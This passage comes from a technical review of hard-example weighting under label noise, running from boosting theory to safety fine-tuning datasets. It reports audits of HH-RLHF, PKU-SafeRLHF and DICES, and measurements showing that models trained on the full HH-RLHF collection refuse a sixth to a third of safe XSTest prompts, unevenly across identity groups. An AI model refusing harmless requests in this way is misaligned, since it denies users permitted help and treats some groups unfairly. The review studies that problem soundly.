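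The loss is lowest when u is about 2.5 and v is about 9.3. Each penalizer then has a score of 0.02 × (2.5 − 9.3), or about −0.14, so the booster misclassifies both. The average loss is 0.56, compared with 0.59 for the best solution that leaves v at zero and classifies everything correctly.

Long and Servedio also proved that neither stopping early nor putting a fixed limit on the size of the voting weights prevents these boosters from failing. They then tested the boosters on 100 larger datasets, each with 4,000 examples, 21 yes-or-no features and 10% of the labels flipped at random. A simple majority vote of the features would have been wrong only on the flipped labels. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost and 30% for LogitBoost. MadaBoost, which caps the weight of misclassified examples, did only a little better, at 27%.

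The theorem is a worst-case result because Long and Servedio choose the dataset after fixing the loss and the noise rate. It doesn't imply that a little noise ruins boosting on ordinary data. Dietterich's experiments show that it often doesn't, since boosting had ties and occasional wins against other methods at 5% noise.

### Is the loss to blame, or the model?

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that many researchers drew the wrong lesson from the theorem. Hundreds of papers had cited it, mostly as proof that convex losses or boosting itself could not handle noise. They attribute the failure to the linear separator, a model that can only add up weighted features and check the sign of the total.

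Their preprint, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), presents a boosting algorithm that works with several kinds of model, using the same losses and general procedure. It fails on Long and Servedio's data with linear separators, but with decision trees or nearest-neighbor classifiers it reaches the best possible prediction at any noise rate below one half, provided the loss treats the two labels symmetrically. A tree does so in one step. Under 10% noise, the tree can give every example a 0.9 probability of being positive, which classifies all four correctly with an average loss of only 0.33. The linear model cannot do this because it must score the large margin example far higher than a penalizer whenever v is zero.

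Long and Servedio had anticipated part of this reply. They noted that a linear model in their construction must make either many errors with small losses or a few with large losses, while a model that can represent any function could make all its errors with equally small losses. They also pointed to differently designed boosters that provably tolerate random noise.

A richer model doesn't always solve the problem, since Dietterich's boosted trees also did badly on noisy labels. Long and Servedio's linear model failed because it was too limited to fit the pattern in the noisy data, even with every possible example available for training. Dietterich's trees were flexible enough to fit the pattern, but they trained on a limited sample in which boosting had given the mislabeled examples half the weight, and then had to classify new examples. Mansour and colleagues deliberately leave out how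 well a classifier does on new examples, so their proof doesn't cover the failure Dietterich found.

Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, do address new examples and are more optimistic. They recommend boosting large trees for many rounds, until the classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones. A large tree can fit a wrong label by changing its prediction in a tiny region around that example, and averaging over many trees shrinks the region further. In their simulations, AdaBoost's error near mislabeled points kept falling as they added rounds. On this view, memorizing a wrong label does little damage if the effect stays local.

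Other researchers have kept simple models and changed the objective. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) uses a non-convex one, and *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) minimizes the worst-case probability of error instead of a convex loss.

### What carries over to large neural networks

Dietterich's comparison is the most directly relevant to safety fine-tuning. The method that emphasized hard examples was the best on clean labels and the worst on noisy ones, so a good result on carefully checked data would not show that hardness weighting is safe on ordinary safety labels. The ranking reversed because mislabeled examples keep looking hard and so keep gaining influence, a problem that does not depend on decision trees.

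The size of the effect may not carry over to fine-tuning. AdaBoost's exponential weights emphasize hard examples much more aggressively than cross-entropy or focal loss, which suggests that those losses would do less harm at the same noise rate. But AdaBoost keeps its early classifiers in the final vote, including those trained before the wrong labels gained much weight. Fine-tuning usually keeps only the final version of the model, so later updates can overwrite what it learned earlier.

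Long and Servedio's theorem applies only weakly to a large network, which can give many different prompts the same moderate probability. It would apply more directly if a developer trained only a linear safety classifier on a frozen model's internal features, since the theorem covers ordinary cross-entropy loss. Mansour and colleagues leave open whether equally stark failures exist for other combinations of model, loss and algorithm. The greater worry for large networks is that they can memorize wrong labels.

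It is uncertain whether that memorization would stay local, as Wyner and colleagues found it did with trees. Lu and colleagues found spillover between prompts with similar gradients in language models, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

These boosting results do not establish what happens when annotators consistently mislabel one kind of request. *ITBoost* (2026), a method for telling noisy examples from hard ones, explicitly excludes such systematic noise from its scope because that noise produces stable, simple errors, which resemble the errors on correctly labeled examples that remain hard.

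## What happens in neural networks when hard examples are emphasized?

Neural networks, like boosted trees, can improve a great deal when training emphasizes hard examples and the labels are mostly right. The best-known gains came in object detection, where a network finds the objects in a photograph and draws a box around each one.

### Gains in object detection

An object detector classifies many regions of each photograph as some kind of object or as background. Most regions show only background, such as sky or grass, and are easy to classify. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, put the imbalance at up to 100,000 background regions per object for detectors that scan the whole image, and about 70 per object for detectors that first pick out promising regions. Since the 1990s, researchers had dealt with this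 imbalance by collecting the background regions that a detector mistook for objects and training on those.

At every training step, online hard-example mining calculates the loss on each of about 4,000 regions from two photographs, removes near-duplicates, and trains on the 128 regions with the highest loss. The standard procedure drew 128 regions at random, with objects making up a quarter of them.

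Object detectors are usually scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Hard-example mining raised average precision from 67.2 to 69.9 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark, from 65.7 to 69.8 on the 2012 version, and from 19.7 to 22.6 on COCO, which is larger and harder. Shrivastava and colleagues also trained on 2,048 regions at a time, both easy and hard, but this reached only 68.7 on VOC 2007, so using more regions does not fully explain the gain.

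Lin, Goyal and colleagues designed focal loss for detectors that classify about 100,000 regions per photograph in a single pass (*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, 2017). On COCO, focal loss with g = 2 scored 34.0, compared with 31.1 for cross-entropy with the best class weights. The score fell to 32.2 at g = 5, which puts more emphasis on hard examples. With a larger network, focal loss scored 36.0 and the best version of hard-example mining scored 32.8.

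A hypothetical example shows why the setting suited these methods. Suppose a photograph has 100,000 background regions at p = 0.99 and 100 object regions at p = 0.3. Under cross-entropy, each background region has a pull of only 0.01, but their combined pull is 1,000, compared with 70 for the objects, or 93% of the total. Under focal loss with g = 2, the background's total drops to about 0.3 while the objects' total stays at about 70. The network can then learn from the objects instead of making tiny improvements on the background.

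Safety data is rarely so imbalanced. The standard recipe that Lu and colleagues reproduced had 20 ordinary instructions for each harmful prompt, and the ordinary instructions also teach the model to be helpful. The detection experiments also did not vary the number of wrong labels. If annotators had overlooked a bicycle, the region containing it would be labeled background and have a high loss, so both methods would emphasize the mistake. The gains suggest that such mistakes were too rare to outweigh the benefit on these benchmarks, but don't show how many the methods could tolerate. Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as doing the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of examples with large errors in case they are outliers.

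### Helping rare groups

Classifiers that learn a misleading shortcut are a closer parallel to over-refusal. In a public dataset of online comments, those that mention certain religions or other demographic groups are toxic more often than the rest. A classifier trained on this dataset learns to associate the mention itself with toxicity, so it misjudges harmless comments about those groups. A safety-tuned model that refuses harmless questions because they contain the word "explosive" makes the same kind of mistake.

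In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) correct such shortcuts by training two models. They train the first briefly and list the training examples it misclassifies. They then train the second on all the data, repeating each listed example many times. For comparison, they also test a form of hard-example mining that continually selects the examples with the highest current loss. The table gives each method's accuracy on the group it handled worst, with average accuracy in brackets.

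| Task | Ordinary training | Continual highest-loss selection | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 75.9% (96.0%) | 86.7% (93.3%) |
| Blond hair or not | 47.2% (95.6%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 81.1% (88.0%) |
| Logical relation between sentences | 67.9% (82.4%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 72.6% (78.6%) |
| Toxic comments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 60.5% (92.5%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |

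Emphasizing the first model's errors helped the worst group in all four tasks but lowered average accuracy somewhat. On toxic comments, the list of errors included 97% of the worst group, which made up 7.8% of the list compared with 0.9% of the training data. More than nine in ten of the repeated examples therefore came from other groups, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how many of those were mislabeled.

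The list worked best when it stayed fixed or changed rarely. On the bird task, updating it every 50 epochs (passes over the data) gave 88.6% on the worst group, but updating it every 20 epochs gave 72.1%, no better than ordinary training. Liu and colleagues leave the reason open. This limits what a safety trainer can take from the result, because the weights in focal loss and DPO change continually and in this respect resemble the weaker variant.

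The method also depended on a small validation set with trustworthy group labels. When Liu and colleagues chose the training settings by average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group fell from 86.7% to 62.5% for birds and from 81.1% to 40.6% for hair color. A developer who wanted to reduce over-refusal this way would need some carefully checked examples of harmless prompts that look harmful.

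### Networks fit correct labels before wrong ones

Large networks can memorize even random labels, but they do so late in training. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in two datasets, handwritten digits and small color photographs. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones.

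In another experiment, Arpit and colleagues trained 100 networks from different random starting points for one epoch each. With real data, many images were consistently easy and others consistently hard. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. They concluded that easy examples share patterns that a network learns quickly, and that there are few such patterns when labels are random.

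*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, uses gradients to explain why networks fit correctly labeled examples before mislabeled ones. Correctly labeled examples of one class produce gradients in similar directions, which add up. Randomly mislabeled examples produce gradients in conflicting directions, which largely cancel out. The mislabeled examples have much effect only after the gradients from correct labels have shrunk.

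This order makes high loss a better sign of error as training proceeds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong at random. Before training, loss is unrelated to whether a label is wrong, so the 100 examples with the highest loss include about 10 errors. Once the network has learned the general pattern, it may still have a high loss on all 100 errors and on only 50 unusual examples with correct labels. Two-thirds of the high-loss examples would then have wrong labels. If training continues until the network has memorized every label, the loss on the errors falls too, and high loss no longer helps identify them.

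Emphasizing high-loss examples is therefore least risky at the start of training, when mislabeled examples are a small share of those selected, and most risky in the middle. A pretrained chat model may begin near that middle stage.

Developers can slow the memorization of wrong labels without identifying which labels are wrong. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, hindered the fitting of random labels more than the other techniques they tried, with little loss of accuracy on real data. Giving hard examples more weight should make wrong labels easier to memorize.

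### Emphasis by loss and by uncertainty

Shin, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?*, asked why contradictory strategies had all seemed to work on noisy data. Some methods emphasize uncertain examples, while others discard them. Similarly, some favor examples with high loss, while others favor those with low loss.

Uncertainty here means how much the network's probability for the recorded label has varied over recent epochs. If a label is wrong at random, the network usually keeps giving it a low probability, so the loss is high but the uncertainty is low. An example near the boundary between two classes has high uncertainty because the network's prediction keeps changing. Emphasizing uncertain examples can therefore focus training on difficult cases without selecting most of the random errors.

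Loss separates wrong labels from correct ones less well when the errors follow a pattern. Shin and colleagues compared scattered errors, which can turn any class into any other, with swaps, which always confuse the same two classes. At a 40% error rate, examples with scattered errors had clearly higher losses than correctly labeled examples, but examples with swapped labels had losses similar to those of correctly labeled ones.

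The next table gives test accuracy on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). In every row, 40% of the training labels are wrong.

| Dataset | Type of error | Plain training | Emphasis on uncertain examples | Selection of low-loss examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% swapped | 71.8% | 78.0% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% swapped, 10% scattered | 79.6% | 84.9% | 80.6% |
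| CIFAR-10 | 20% swapped, 20% scattered | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% swapped | 45.3% | 50.3% | 47.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30% swapped, 10% scattered | 49.9% | 56.2% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% swapped, 20% scattered | 53.0% | 58.2% | 54.2% |

Plain training did better as scattered errors replaced swaps, even though the total number of errors stayed the same. This matters because safety labels often have only two values. With ten classes and 40% scattered errors, the correct label still appears on 60% of a class's examples and each wrong label on about 4%. With only "refuse" and "answer", every error in a class goes to the same wrong label, so the split is 60 to 40. The same error rate is therefore more dangerous in two-label safety data than in a dataset where errors are scattered across many classes.

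Emphasizing uncertain examples beat plain training in every row, so some kinds of hardness weighting can help even when many labels are wrong. But the benefit depended on the network. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels swapped, the same method reduced accuracy from 35.4% to 31.4% in one older architecture and from 29.8% to 28.2% in another.

Shin and colleagues also compared ways of weighting examples within their own method, which gives zero weight to likely errors. On CIFAR-100 with 40% swaps, accuracy was 57.1% with equal weights, 52.4% with emphasis on low loss, 55.7% with emphasis on uncertainty, and 59.5% with emphasis on examples that had both properties. The method was apparently still screening out likely errors, since equal weights did far better than plain training, which reached 45.3%. If so, favoring easy examples lowered accuracy once most of the errors were gone, because it reduced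 the weight of the examples from which the network still had the most to learn.

None of these comparisons includes a method that emphasizes high-loss examples, as hard-example mining and focal loss do. The study supports the narrower conclusion that the choice of hardness measure can determine whether emphasis selects informative examples or mislabeled ones.

### Focal loss against losses that back off

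Pellegrino and colleagues compared focal loss, on data with wrong labels, with cross-entropy and two losses that reduce the influence of the hardest examples. The first, Blurry Loss, is −p^g log p, where p is the probability the network gives the recorded label. It resembles focal loss but shrinks the loss when p is low instead of when p is high. Below p = e^(−1/g), or about 0.29 when g = 0.8, its gradient changes direction and pushes the network away from the recorded label. The second, Piecewise-zero Loss, is cross-entropy that ignores every example whose p is below a cutoff. It needs an epoch of normal training first, because otherwise it would ignore many correct labels before the network had learned anything.

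Pellegrino and colleagues randomly changed 10% to 40% of the labels in four image datasets, then used each trained network's predictions on held-out portions of the data to find the wrong labels. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of wrong labels found with the share of flagged labels that were wrong. A perfect score is 1. They didn't report how accurately the networks classified new images, but a network that has learned fewer of the wrong labels should score higher, so the F1 score is indirect evidence about the harm from each loss.

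| Dataset | Wrong labels | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Blurry Loss | Piecewise-zero Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10% | 0.969 | 0.960 | 0.979 | 0.974 |
| MNIST (digits) | 40% | 0.973 | 0.963 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10% | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.826 | 0.818 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 40% | 0.918 | 0.896 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
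| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 0.769 | 0.801 | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 0.503 | 0.520 | 0.507 | 0.510 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 0.712 | 0.718 | 0.800 | 0.801 |

Focal loss did slightly better than cross-entropy on both CIFAR datasets at every error rate and slightly worse on MNIST at every rate. On Fashion-MNIST, it did better at 10% and worse from 20% upwards. These results count against the prediction that focal loss always makes a network learn more of the wrong labels. However, part of its success at 10% came from the detection procedure, which Pellegrino and colleagues found was more conservative with focal loss and so flagged fewer correct labels.

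Putting less emphasis on hard examples made a much larger difference when label errors were common. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, both new losses scored 0.912, compared with 0.801 for focal loss. With 10% wrong labels, the gaps were small on most datasets, and focal loss had the highest score on two of them. The comparison favored the new losses, because Pellegrino and colleagues reported results for them at the best settings for each dataset and error rate but used standard settings for the other losses.

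They repeated the test on CIFAR images that online workers had labeled, with error rates of about 9% and 40%. The two losses that discount hard examples again did best. But like any such method, they would also discount correct labels on unusual questions, such as the one about picric acid.

### Random and human-made errors in language models

Pretraining gives a language model considerable protection against random label errors. The model already represents much of what a task requires, and scattered wrong labels don't form a consistent pattern that it could learn instead. Many human errors are systematic, however, so they often do form such a pattern.

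Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested this difference on tweets in which experts had labeled each word's part of speech. They put errors into up to 20% of the labels. Some errors were uniformly random, and others followed typical confusions between classes but ignored the text. The rest were human errors, introduced by replacing expert labels with labels that other annotators had given.

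They then trained DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, on each version. Its accuracy on expert labels stayed high with both kinds of artificial noise, but fell roughly in proportion to the error rate with the more challenging kinds of human error. This pattern implies that even a low rate of such errors reduces accuracy.

Testing on labels with the same kinds of errors as the training labels hid the damage. When 5% of the labels came from dissenting annotators, the model scored 89.3% on test labels with similar errors and 92.8% on expert labels. When the labels were instead the majority vote of online workers, which differed from the experts' choice about 20% of the time, the model again scored 89.3% on the workers' labels but only 82.0% on the experts'. A safety developer could be misled in the same way if the annotators who wrongly mark chemistry questions "refuse" also label the test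 set, because a model that has learned their mistake will look accurate.

Chong and colleagues found that losses on artificial errors were high and distinctive, while losses on human errors overlapped much more with those on correct labels. Real errors in a set of film reviews, confirmed by online workers, showed the same overlap. Hardness weighting would therefore pick out human errors less sharply than random ones. This is only limited reassurance, since the losses overlap partly because the model has already learned the errors.

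*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) shows that the protection against random errors also has limits. It reports results for three fine-tuned models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). In one task, the models learned to classify reviews as positive or negative from training data in which 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels had been flipped at random. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy on clean test data fell by 0.6 percentage points for GPT-2, 3.7 for Qwen2 and 2.5 for Llama-2. With 40% flipped, it fell by 15.8, 36.7 and 9.0 points, which left Qwen2 at 57.7%, not far above guessing.

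Some of the figures are irregular and need caution. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of labels flipped than with none. On a question-answering task, where the study substituted unrelated answers, Llama-2 scored 85.7 with clean data, 52.2 with 30% wrong answers and 73.9 with 40%. The broader pattern is clearer. In the two-label task, random errors did modest damage at 20% and severe damage to at least some models as the rate approached one half, where the labels would carry no information.

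*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* also tests wrong labels and untidy text separately. Typing and grammatical errors in the reviews changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, did not make GPT-2 more robust to wrong labels. With 40% of labels flipped, GPT-2 reached 73.9% accuracy with LoRA and 75.5% when all its parameters were trained. The study did not test human errors or hardness weighting, so its results are a baseline for plain fine-tuning and do not show how much further emphasizing hard examples would lower accuracy.

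### Which errors make emphasis harmful, and at what rates

None of the network studies trained a model on its highest-loss examples at several error rates, so they provide no measured threshold, but arithmetic can partly substitute for one. If a fraction e of all labels is wrong and a developer keeps the hardest fraction s of the examples, wrong labels can make up at most e/s of the selection. They can outnumber the correct ones only if e is greater than s/2. This requires an overall error rate above 25% if the developer keeps the hardest half of the dataset, or above 5% for the hardest tenth.

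The results of Chong and colleagues show how close real selections come to this limit. They ranked held-out examples by the loss of a model fine-tuned on noisy labels, then checked how many of the label errors, all made by people, appeared near the top. The table shows the share of wrong labels among the hardest examples, calculated from their results.

| Data | Wrong labels overall | Hardest examples kept | Wrong labels among them | Highest possible share |
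|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, dissenting annotators | 5% | 5% | 65% | 100% |
| Tweets, dissenting annotators | 5% | 10% | 44% | 50% |
| Sentence pairs, dissenting annotators | 5% | 5% | 45% | 100% |
| Sentence pairs, dissenting annotators | 5% | 10% | 33% | 50% |
| Tweets, workers' majority vote | 20% | 20% | 47% | 100% |
| Tweets, workers' majority vote | 20% | 41% | 32% | 50% |

Selecting only the hardest examples is therefore dangerous even when few labels are wrong. At an error rate of 5%, between a third and two-thirds of the hardest examples were mislabeled. Random errors would probably be even more concentrated among the hardest examples, because their losses stand out more. This agrees with the boosting experiments, where aggressive weighting began to lose its advantage at 5% random errors.

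Keeping the hardest half is safer, because it can at most double the overall error rate. But this limit applies to the whole dataset, not to each topic. Suppose 100 of 1,000 harmless chemistry questions are wrongly marked "refuse", and the model already answers such questions confidently. The selection may include all 100 wrong labels and almost none of the 900 correct ones, while other topics fill the remaining places. The model would then learn to refuse harmless chemistry questions, even though most labels in the selection were correct.

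Focal loss is a milder way to emphasize hard examples than narrow selection. With random errors in 10% to 40% of image labels, it did not consistently do worse than cross-entropy. When errors were common, though, both did much worse than losses that give hard examples less weight. A developer who suspects random errors in a few percent of safety labels has more reason to avoid narrow selection than to avoid focal loss.

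Consistent human errors are harmful however often they occur and under any of these losses, because the model learns them as though they were correct. Emphasizing hard examples adds to the harm before the model has learned the wrong rule, but may help afterward, as with the "dangerous gas" prompts. Which effect is stronger in safety data depends on how often annotators make the same mistake and how many correctly labeled exceptions remain.

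## How often are safety labels wrong, and how often are they contested?

Published error rates for safety data range from about 2% to more than 80%, mainly because researchers count different things as errors. Some check whether a label fits its text. Others check whether the preferred response in a pair is safe, which annotators often weren't asked to decide. Contested examples are a separate matter because they have no correct label to check against.

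### Comparing each label with its neighbors

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, searched for label errors in 11 datasets suitable for training harmless language models. Their algorithm changed an average of 6.16% of the labels. It has no answer key and instead assumes that texts with similar meanings should have the same correct label. It works in four steps:

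1. Convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. Find each text's nearest neighbors and count how often their labels agree.
3. Use these counts to estimate how often annotators marked harmless texts harmful, and the reverse. If they had flipped a random 10% of the labels, for instance, three neighbors with the same correct label would all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³).
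4. Among texts with the same recorded label, flag those whose neighbors support it least.

The 11 datasets come from five collections. Seven of the datasets use the same two million online comments, called Civil Comments, each with labels for a different category, such as toxicity, insults or threats. The algorithm changed between 2.2% and 5.7% of the labels in these seven. The table shows the toxicity labels and the four sets of conversations with AI models.

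| Dataset | Labels changed | Harmless texts marked harmful (estimate) | Harmful texts marked harmless (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxicity | 4.8% | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.5% | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| BeaverTails | 7.0% | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.4% | 17.4% | 18.7% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.1% | 49.8% | 50.2% |

The estimated error rates are well above the share of labels changed, because the algorithm corrects labels cautiously. The two highest shares are partly due to how Zhu and colleagues prepared the data. In each Anthropic Harmless pair, they labelled one conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful", even when both were harmful, which left labels no better than chance. In Anthropic Red-Team, they cut long conversations into single exchanges and gave each one the label of the whole, so an assistant's innocent question about what the user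 needed help with could be labelled "harmful". Without these two datasets, the average share of labels changed is 4.5%.

Zhu and colleagues also asked in-house annotators to recheck the toxicity labels of 1,000 comments that the algorithm had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. The annotators rejected 415 of the flagged labels and 189 of the unflagged ones, so more than half of the algorithm's corrections would have replaced labels that the annotators considered right. Most of these mistaken corrections would have changed "non-toxic" to "toxic", which encourages over-refusal. If the same rates hold for the whole dataset, the annotators would reject about 20% of its labels, and the algorithm would have flagged only about a tenth of those.

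Many of these labels are probably contested rather than simply wrong. A comment's toxicity score is the share of raters who called it toxic, and Zhu and colleagues labeled comments toxic at a threshold of 0.3. A comment that four in ten raters found toxic is therefore labeled toxic, even though most raters disagreed.

The neighbor method also has trouble with the two kinds of example that matter most for hardness weighting. If annotators mark every "dangerous gas" prompt harmful, the neighbors' labels all match and the algorithm detects no errors. The correctly labeled question about disposing of picric acid may be surrounded by prompts about explosives labeled "refuse", so the algorithm may flag it as an error.

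Even a 4.5% error rate is a concern for hard-example mining, because wrong labels could make up almost half of the hardest tenth of the data.

### "Preferred" does not mean "safe"

Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify both responses in 92,840 preference pairs as safe or unsafe, using a policy that covered dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. The model classified 82.2% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in the single-turn part of HH-RLHF as safe. Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. This left 10,931 pairs, or 11.8%, which they used for their training experiments.

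Truly inverted pairs are rare in PKU-SafeRLHF, although one paper describes the dataset's safety labels as effectively inverted. The paper's totals are enough to calculate how often each combination of verdicts occurred.

| Judge's verdict on the pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
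| Preferred unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs have two harmful responses, and the annotators marked the less harmful one, as the task required. Most HH-RLHF pairs have two safe responses, as would be expected given that about 73% of the full collection comes from conversations in which workers asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful response, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit by Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024). These labels can be correct about helpfulness but contain no information about safety.

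The trouble comes from using preference labels as safety labels, and annotator carelessness explains little of it. In the larger version of PKU-SafeRLHF that Zhu and colleagues studied, each response had its own "safe" or "unsafe" label, and their algorithm changed only 4.5% of those. The annotators had recorded what a safety trainer needs to know in these separate labels, not in their choice of a preferred response.

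Some pairs are inverted. One HH-RLHF prompt asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, and the preferred response agrees to help while the rejected one declines. Training on this pair teaches the model to comply with a request it should refuse. A pair with two harmful responses causes a different problem, because it teaches the model which harmful answer to favor and contains no example of a refusal.

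The mismatch also undermines Kumar and colleagues' measure of hardness, which compares the model's own answer with the safe and unsafe responses. In unscreened pairs, both responses are often safe or both unsafe, so the comparison would mean little for those pairs.

### What models learned from HH-RLHF

Chehbouni and colleagues audited the "harmless" part of HH-RLHF, which is meant for safety training. Crowdworkers had tried to provoke a model into harmful responses and then picked the more harmful of two responses, without being given a definition of harm. The auditors read a random 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 preferred conversations and found only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining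 43.7% were harmful and were preferred because the alternative was worse.

Only one person read each conversation, so the audit can't show how often a second reader would have disagreed. The 43.7% is far above the 6.6% of preferred responses that Kumar and colleagues' judge found unsafe in HH-RLHF. Much of the gap is probably because the audit covered only conversations in which workers were trying to elicit harm.

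Some of the workers' prompts were harmless too, such as a question about whether time flows only forward and another about what the model would write with alphabet soup. A developer who treated every prompt in this part of the collection as harmful and paired each one with a refusal would mislabel the harmless ones.

To see what models learn from HH-RLHF, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models that had little or no earlier safety training. They fine-tuned each one on the preferred responses and then applied DPO. One version used only the "helpful" part of the collection, another used all of it, and a third left out every prompt containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the models on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that superficially resemble them. Each cell gives the share of safe prompts refused, followed by the share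 of unsafe prompts refused.

| Model | Helpful part only | Full collection | Without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

After training on the full collection, the models refused many more unsafe prompts, but they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. Some of these responses may not be refusals in the usual sense, because Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model says it doesn't understand. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full collection and in 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone. The model had apparently learned to imitate the failed responses that workers preferred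 to harmful ones.

Refusal rates also differed by group. When Chehbouni and colleagues inserted different identity terms into the same safe questions about discrimination, GPT-2 refused 92% of those with "African American" and 88% of those with "Hispanic", compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part of the collection, where workers often tried to elicit abuse, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpful part. This pattern is consistent with the models having learned to associate certain groups with refusal.

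Removing prompts with identity terms reduced refusals of safe questions for nearly all the terms tested, which supports this explanation. But it also made all three models refuse fewer unsafe prompts, so some of the improvement may come from less safety data. The experiment used plain DPO and did not test whether extra hardness weighting would strengthen the association.

### One hundred raters for each conversation

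Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, too few to tell a mistake from a difference of opinion. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States and had each of them rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe responses. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A rater who answered "yes" to any of them was counted as judging the conversation unsafe.

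Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters, or 15%, for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or rating every conversation the same way. The remaining 104 still disagreed often. About 60% of their ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Careless work therefore cannot explain all the disagreement, although Aroyo and colleagues say they could not fully separate sincere disagreement from error.

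Safety experts had also labeled each conversation, and the crowd's majority verdict differed from the expert label on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. A developer who treats the expert labels as correct would conclude that the crowd mislabeled about a third of the conversations, usually by being too permissive. A developer who thinks that safety should reflect the views of ordinary users might instead conclude that the experts were too strict.

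That figure shouldn't be applied to safety data in general, because Aroyo and colleagues deliberately chose provocative conversations. The raters also judged the chatbot's last response using a broad definition of safety that included political opinions and product endorsements. They did not decide whether the chatbot should have refused.

### How a majority vote hides the disagreement

A single safety label can hide disagreement among raters. In one conversation reported in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a user tells a chatbot that they are going to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when they return. Of 104 US raters, 61 judged this unsafe, 35 judged it safe, and the rest were unsure. Seventy percent of the Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters.

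With a typical panel of three raters, the label would depend heavily on who was asked. Three raters drawn at random from all 104 would produce a majority for "unsafe" about 63% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for three Black raters and about 30% for three White raters. The dataset would record only the majority label, so a two-to-one vote would look the same as a unanimous one.

Adding more raters doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that for each of 1,000 similar prompts, 70% of raters would refuse and 30% would answer. If panels of three labeled the prompts by majority vote, about 784 would be labeled "refuse" and 216 "answer". If the model treated the prompts alike and learned these proportions, each "answer" label would have a loss of about 1.5 and each "refuse" label about 0.24. Hardness weighting would then emphasize the "answer" labels, even though the labels differ only because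 of which raters happened to be on each panel.

With panels of 101 raters, nearly all 1,000 prompts would get the label "refuse". The model could learn to refuse them with near certainty, even though 30% of raters disagree with that label. The loss would then be so low that the prompts would look easy. With a small panel, the same disagreement would look like label noise.

### Why annotators disagree about preference pairs

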